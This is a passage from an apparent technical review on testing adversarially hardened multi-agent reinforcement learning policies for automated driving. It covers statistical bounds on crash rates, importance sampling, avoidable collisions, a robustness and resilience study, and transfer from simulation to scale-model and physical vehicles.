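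The two newly trained adversaries also provide a check on each other. Each defender should collide most often when facing the adversary trained against it. If the adversary trained against C had made D collide on 20% of trips, the 16% from D's own adversary would underestimate how often D can be made to collide, and that adversary would need more training.

### How many episodes a low crash rate needs

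If a defender collides with probability $p$ per episode, it gets through $n$ independent episodes without a collision with probability $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a defender completes 300 independent episodes without a collision, the 95% upper confidence limit on its collision rate is 0.99%. A defender that crashes on one trip in 100 would still pass such a test about one time in 20. For the 100 collision-free episodes of Lifshits and colleagues, the limit is almost 3%, even if all the episodes are independent. Running 30 scenes ten times each in a simulator without randomness produces only 30 independent results, which raises the limit to 9.5%.

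Comparing two defenders takes more episodes. Testers need about 4,700 episodes for each defender to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the collision rate from 1% to 0.5% at the usual 5% significance level.

Crash rates on real roads are far lower. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the average human driver's rate as 3 crashes per million miles. An automated car would have to drive about a million miles without a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher.

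Liu and colleagues shorten the test with *importance sampling*. Their simulated traffic makes dangerous manoeuvres much more common than they really are, and the calculation gives each resulting crash less weight to correct for this. Suppose a sharp cut-in happens in one ordinary episode in 10,000, and the testers make it happen in half of the test episodes. Each crash after a cut-in then counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a crash. If 1,000 test episodes produce 100 such crashes, the estimated rate of crashes from cut-ins is one in 50,000 ordinary episodes.

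Liu and colleagues used this method to estimate that Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, would crash about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Autoware is not a policy hardened by adversarial training, so this estimate provides little evidence about the defences above. The method also requires knowing how often each manoeuvre occurs in ordinary traffic. Nobody knows these frequencies for drivers who set out to cause a crash, so importance sampling can't replace the worst-case test.

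### Several training runs, and competent attackers

Running more test episodes gives a more precise result for one trained policy, but it doesn't show whether the same training method would produce an equally good policy again. Suppose a developer trains five defenders that differ only in their random seeds, and new adversaries make them collide on 2%, 3%, 3%, 4% and 28% of trips. The mean is 8%, but a developer who trained only once would most likely have seen a result between 2% and 4%.

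Attackers vary between training runs too. Testing each of five defenders against three new adversaries takes 15 adversary training runs. The result reported for each defender should come from the most damaging of its three adversaries, because a real attacker would also keep the best attempt. A company that plans to release only one policy can put most of this effort into attacking it.

Wachi's experiments showed that a poorly trained attacker can make a vulnerable car look safe. Testers can check for this by first training their attacker against an unhardened defender. If the attacker does little damage there, its failure against the hardened defender is not evidence that the defender is robust.

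Researchers should plot the collision rate against the attacker's training time. If the rate is 4% after 1 million steps, 15% after 10 million and 22% after 20 million, the attacker is still improving, and 22% is only a lower limit on the collision rate it could cause.

### Collisions the defender could have avoided

Testers should count collisions that no driver could have avoided separately from the rest. For a car that cuts in, a braking calculation identifies many of them. Suppose that the other car enters the lane $d$ metres ahead, travelling $\Delta v$ slower than the defender, and that the defender takes $t$ seconds to react. To avoid a collision by braking alone, it has to slow down at

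$$a=\frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(d-\Delta v\,t)}$$

With a speed difference of 5 m/s and a reaction time of half a second, a car must brake at 1.7 m/s² if the gap is 10 m and at 5 m/s² if the gap is 5 m. At 3 m it must brake at 25 m/s², roughly three times what an ordinary car can manage on a dry road.

Liu and colleagues compare the required braking with how hard drivers braked in 11,701 recorded cut-ins. In their high-risk cases, the tested car has to brake harder than all but about 1% of those drivers did. They label a case infeasible if it requires harder braking than any recorded driver managed, and leave it out of the test.

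The limit is approximate. A braking calculation leaves out swerving, which might let a car escape, and a case that no recorded driver handled may still be solvable. Replaying the case with an expert driver, as Mei and colleagues do in their solvability check, covers more responses.

Whether a collision counts as avoidable also depends on when the calculation starts. A defender that follows other cars at 3 m will have many collisions that were unavoidable by the time the attack began, but it could have kept a larger gap. Testers can rewind each collision one second at a time and search for an escape from each point. If an escape exists two seconds before impact but not one second before, the defender made its decisive mistake in between.

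Suppose that 40 of 1,000 attacks end in a collision, and that in 10 of them the defender could not have avoided it even from the start of the episode. The main result is 30 avoidable collisions in 990 solvable episodes, or 3.0%. The other 10 belong in a separate column, since they may involve attacks that only other road users or road designers could prevent.

### Travel time and caution

Liu and colleagues also grade how cautiously the tested car drives, on a five-step scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative. Autoware passed 6 of their 14 tests of basic driving skills, but its level of caution varied across the tests it passed. It had no collisions in 36 cut-in cases, and in 81% of them it drove more cautiously than normal before the other car entered its lane. It also had no collisions when a car travelling in the same direction drifted partly into its lane, but in 51% of those cases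 its driving before the drift was graded aggressive. Caution did not guarantee safety. On left turns across oncoming traffic, Autoware was ultra-conservative while approaching the turn in 66% of cases and still collided in 2.6%.

A car can also avoid a collision and then get stuck. In *COSAFE*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe two automated cars with conflicting paths at an intersection. If a separate emergency system takes over each car, the cars may avoid a collision but then wait for each other indefinitely. COSAFE, their roadside system for coordinating such cars, therefore checks for deadlock and stalling as well as for collisions and missed stop signals.

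A test report should give the share of unfinished trips and the average travel time, with and without an adversary. Unfinished trips have to count as taking the full time limit. If testers drop them from the average, a defender that stalls on its hardest trips will appear to drive faster.

### The October 2025 study of robustness and resilience

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) contains the broadest test of frozen policies under disturbance. Three of its 18 tasks involve traffic, all simulated in SUMO. In one, a team of agents times the signals on a five-by-five grid of junctions. In the other two, a platoon catches up with a leading vehicle or slows down behind it. The remaining tasks involve robot hands, groups of quadcopters and power grids.

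The study reports 82,620 experiments, the product of 5 random seeds, 18 tasks, 34 model configurations and 27 test settings. By that arithmetic, it tested 3,060 trained models in 27 ways each. One setting was clean performance. The others applied 13 disturbances, each with two measures:

- *Robustness* is the return while the disturbance lasts.
- *Resilience* is the return after it ends, starting from the state in which it left the team.

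A platoon might keep its spacing fairly well while one car misbehaves but never close the gaps afterwards, so the two measures can differ.

Six disturbances changed what the agents observed, six changed their actions, and one changed the environment, such as the vehicles' maximum acceleration. The changes to observations and actions were random, chosen to do the most harm at that moment, or produced by a trained attacker. They affected either all agents slightly or one agent more strongly.

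Models that performed better without disturbances also tended to do better under mild ones, but this relationship weakened as the disturbances did more damage. Robustness carried over poorly between changes to observations, actions and the environment, and between disturbances that affected one agent and those that affected all of them. MADDPG was more robust to altered actions, while MAPPO and the related algorithm HAPPO were more robust to altered observations. A platoon that tolerates noisy sensors therefore needs a separate test with a compromised member.

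Li and colleagues call these kinds of robustness "uncorrelated", but their analysis shows only that correlations were lower between kinds of disturbance than within them, not that they were zero. The significance tests may also overstate the evidence. Their reported degrees of freedom imply 156 and 144 correlations, but 13 disturbances form only 78 distinct pairs, and the 12 that affect either one agent or all of them form only 66. Counting every pair twice would give 156 for the 13 disturbances, and also pairing each disturbance with itself would give 144 for the 12.

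Training settings, known as *hyperparameters*, influenced the results more than the choice of algorithm in 9 of the 18 tasks. Three changes generally helped:

- letting the value network learn faster than the policy,
- using an activation function called Leaky ReLU, which still passes on a weak signal when its input is negative, and
- keeping the saved version of the model with the best combined score for clean performance, robustness and resilience, rather than the last one.

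Two common techniques for stabilising value estimates, GAE and PopArt, made results worse on average. Having all agents share one network did too, although it helped when the agents were alike.

With the best settings for each task, clean performance rose by 53% on average, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%. The same settings also improved ERNIE, the smoothness-based defence, on all three measures. These gains are probably overstated, because Li and colleagues chose the settings by their scores on the same measures they reported. A fairer test would choose settings with some disturbances and report results on others. The gains still show that tuning alone can account for large differences between defences.

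None of the disturbances was a separate hostile vehicle. The closest was a trained attacker that altered one team member's actions, which is similar to compromising one car in a platoon.

### From simulation to physical vehicles

The earliest relevant test on hardware took place at a roundabout in a 1:25 model city at the University of Delaware. *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer* (Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues, 2019) trained two cars in SUMO with PPO. Each car led a group of vehicles towards the roundabout from a different side, and the policy had to reduce delay where the groups met. During training, an adversary with the opposite reward added small errors to the cars' observations, actions or both. The policies then drove the model cars without further training ("zero-shot").

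| Training | Mean travel time | Trials | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard car-following rule) | 23.6 s | 47 | 0 |
| Learned, no errors | 22.8 s | 32 | 0 |
| Random errors in observations and actions | 25.8 s | 26 | 0 |
| Adversary alters observations and actions | 22.1 s | 29 | 0 |
| Adversary alters actions only | 22.1 s | 23 | 0 |
| Adversary alters observations only | 21.4 s | 26 | 10 |

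The fastest policy was also the only one that crashed. Adversarial training with errors in both observations and actions did much better than training with random errors in both, but it saved only 0.7 seconds compared with training without errors. The adversarially trained policy completed 29 trials without a crash, which is consistent with a crash rate of up to 9.8%. Chalaki and colleagues deployed one policy for each kind of training, so the crashes may be due to one unlucky training run.

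The adversary was also absent from the physical trials, where the main disturbance was a random delay of up to four seconds in releasing a group of cars. The experiment therefore tested whether adversarial training helps a policy transfer from the simulator to the model city, not whether the policy can withstand an attack. *Simulation to Scaled City* (2018), an earlier study in the same city, had found that direct transfer worked poorly, but that transfer succeeded when random errors were added during training.

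Later experiments showed that policies can collide far more often on hardware than in simulation, even without an adversary. In *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies with MAPPO and ran each on three 1:18-scale cars at once. Collisions per 100 m rose from 0.37 in the training simulator to 2.10 in a more exact simulation of the laboratory and 4.49 in the laboratory itself, a twelvefold increase overall. However, the results varied widely between runs and came from only three trained policies. Average speed fell only slightly, from 0.76 to 0.73 m/s. The main test used three cars because collisions were too frequent in preliminary trials with more, for example five.

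Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, used 1:10-scale cars that exchange messages. They trained their policies to handle delayed messages and worst-case errors in observations, and added a control barrier function as a safety filter. On two miniature highways with up to two obstacles, the full method had no collisions, while a version without the filter had one to three in each condition. The paper's table shows that the version without the filter also took longer to finish in every scenario, although the text describes it as faster in some. The table gives collision counts but not the number of trials. None of the obstacles was a hostile vehicle. *MARL-CC* (2025) also reports moving a policy from simulation to five miniature cars, but doesn't mention an adversary.

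Other researchers have put hostile vehicles on test tracks, but they were testing driving systems in general. In *Video2Track*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) control a physical vehicle that adjusts its path as the tested car responds, to produce a near miss of a chosen severity. They measure severity by the predicted time between one vehicle leaving the point where the paths cross and the other arriving there. On average, the smallest gap was within half a second of the target for each of the four targets. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform on which surrounding vehicles, simulated or physical, become more aggressive when the tested car copes well, and *MetAdv* (2025) connects adversarial simulations to physical vehicles. Liu and colleagues also tested real cars on a closed track. A Tesla passed their tests of both driving skills they tried, but two skills are too few for a general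 verdict.

*Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a full-size race car that has driven close to opponents at high speed. However, the car's developers used simulation for repeatable tests of adversarial interaction.

A literature search up to October 2026 found no experiment in which a hardened reinforcement learning policy drove physical vehicles in traffic while another physical vehicle tried to defeat it. Such tests may exist under other names, or companies may have run them without publishing the results.

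Scale models would make a first version affordable. Beerwerth and colleagues' runs lasted 18 seconds each, and 300 runs of that length would take an hour and a half of driving. Training the attacker on the cars would take much longer, since 20 million steps of a tenth of a second each would require 23 days of nonstop driving. Researchers could instead train it in a simulation matched to the laboratory, then run the most damaging attacks on the cars.
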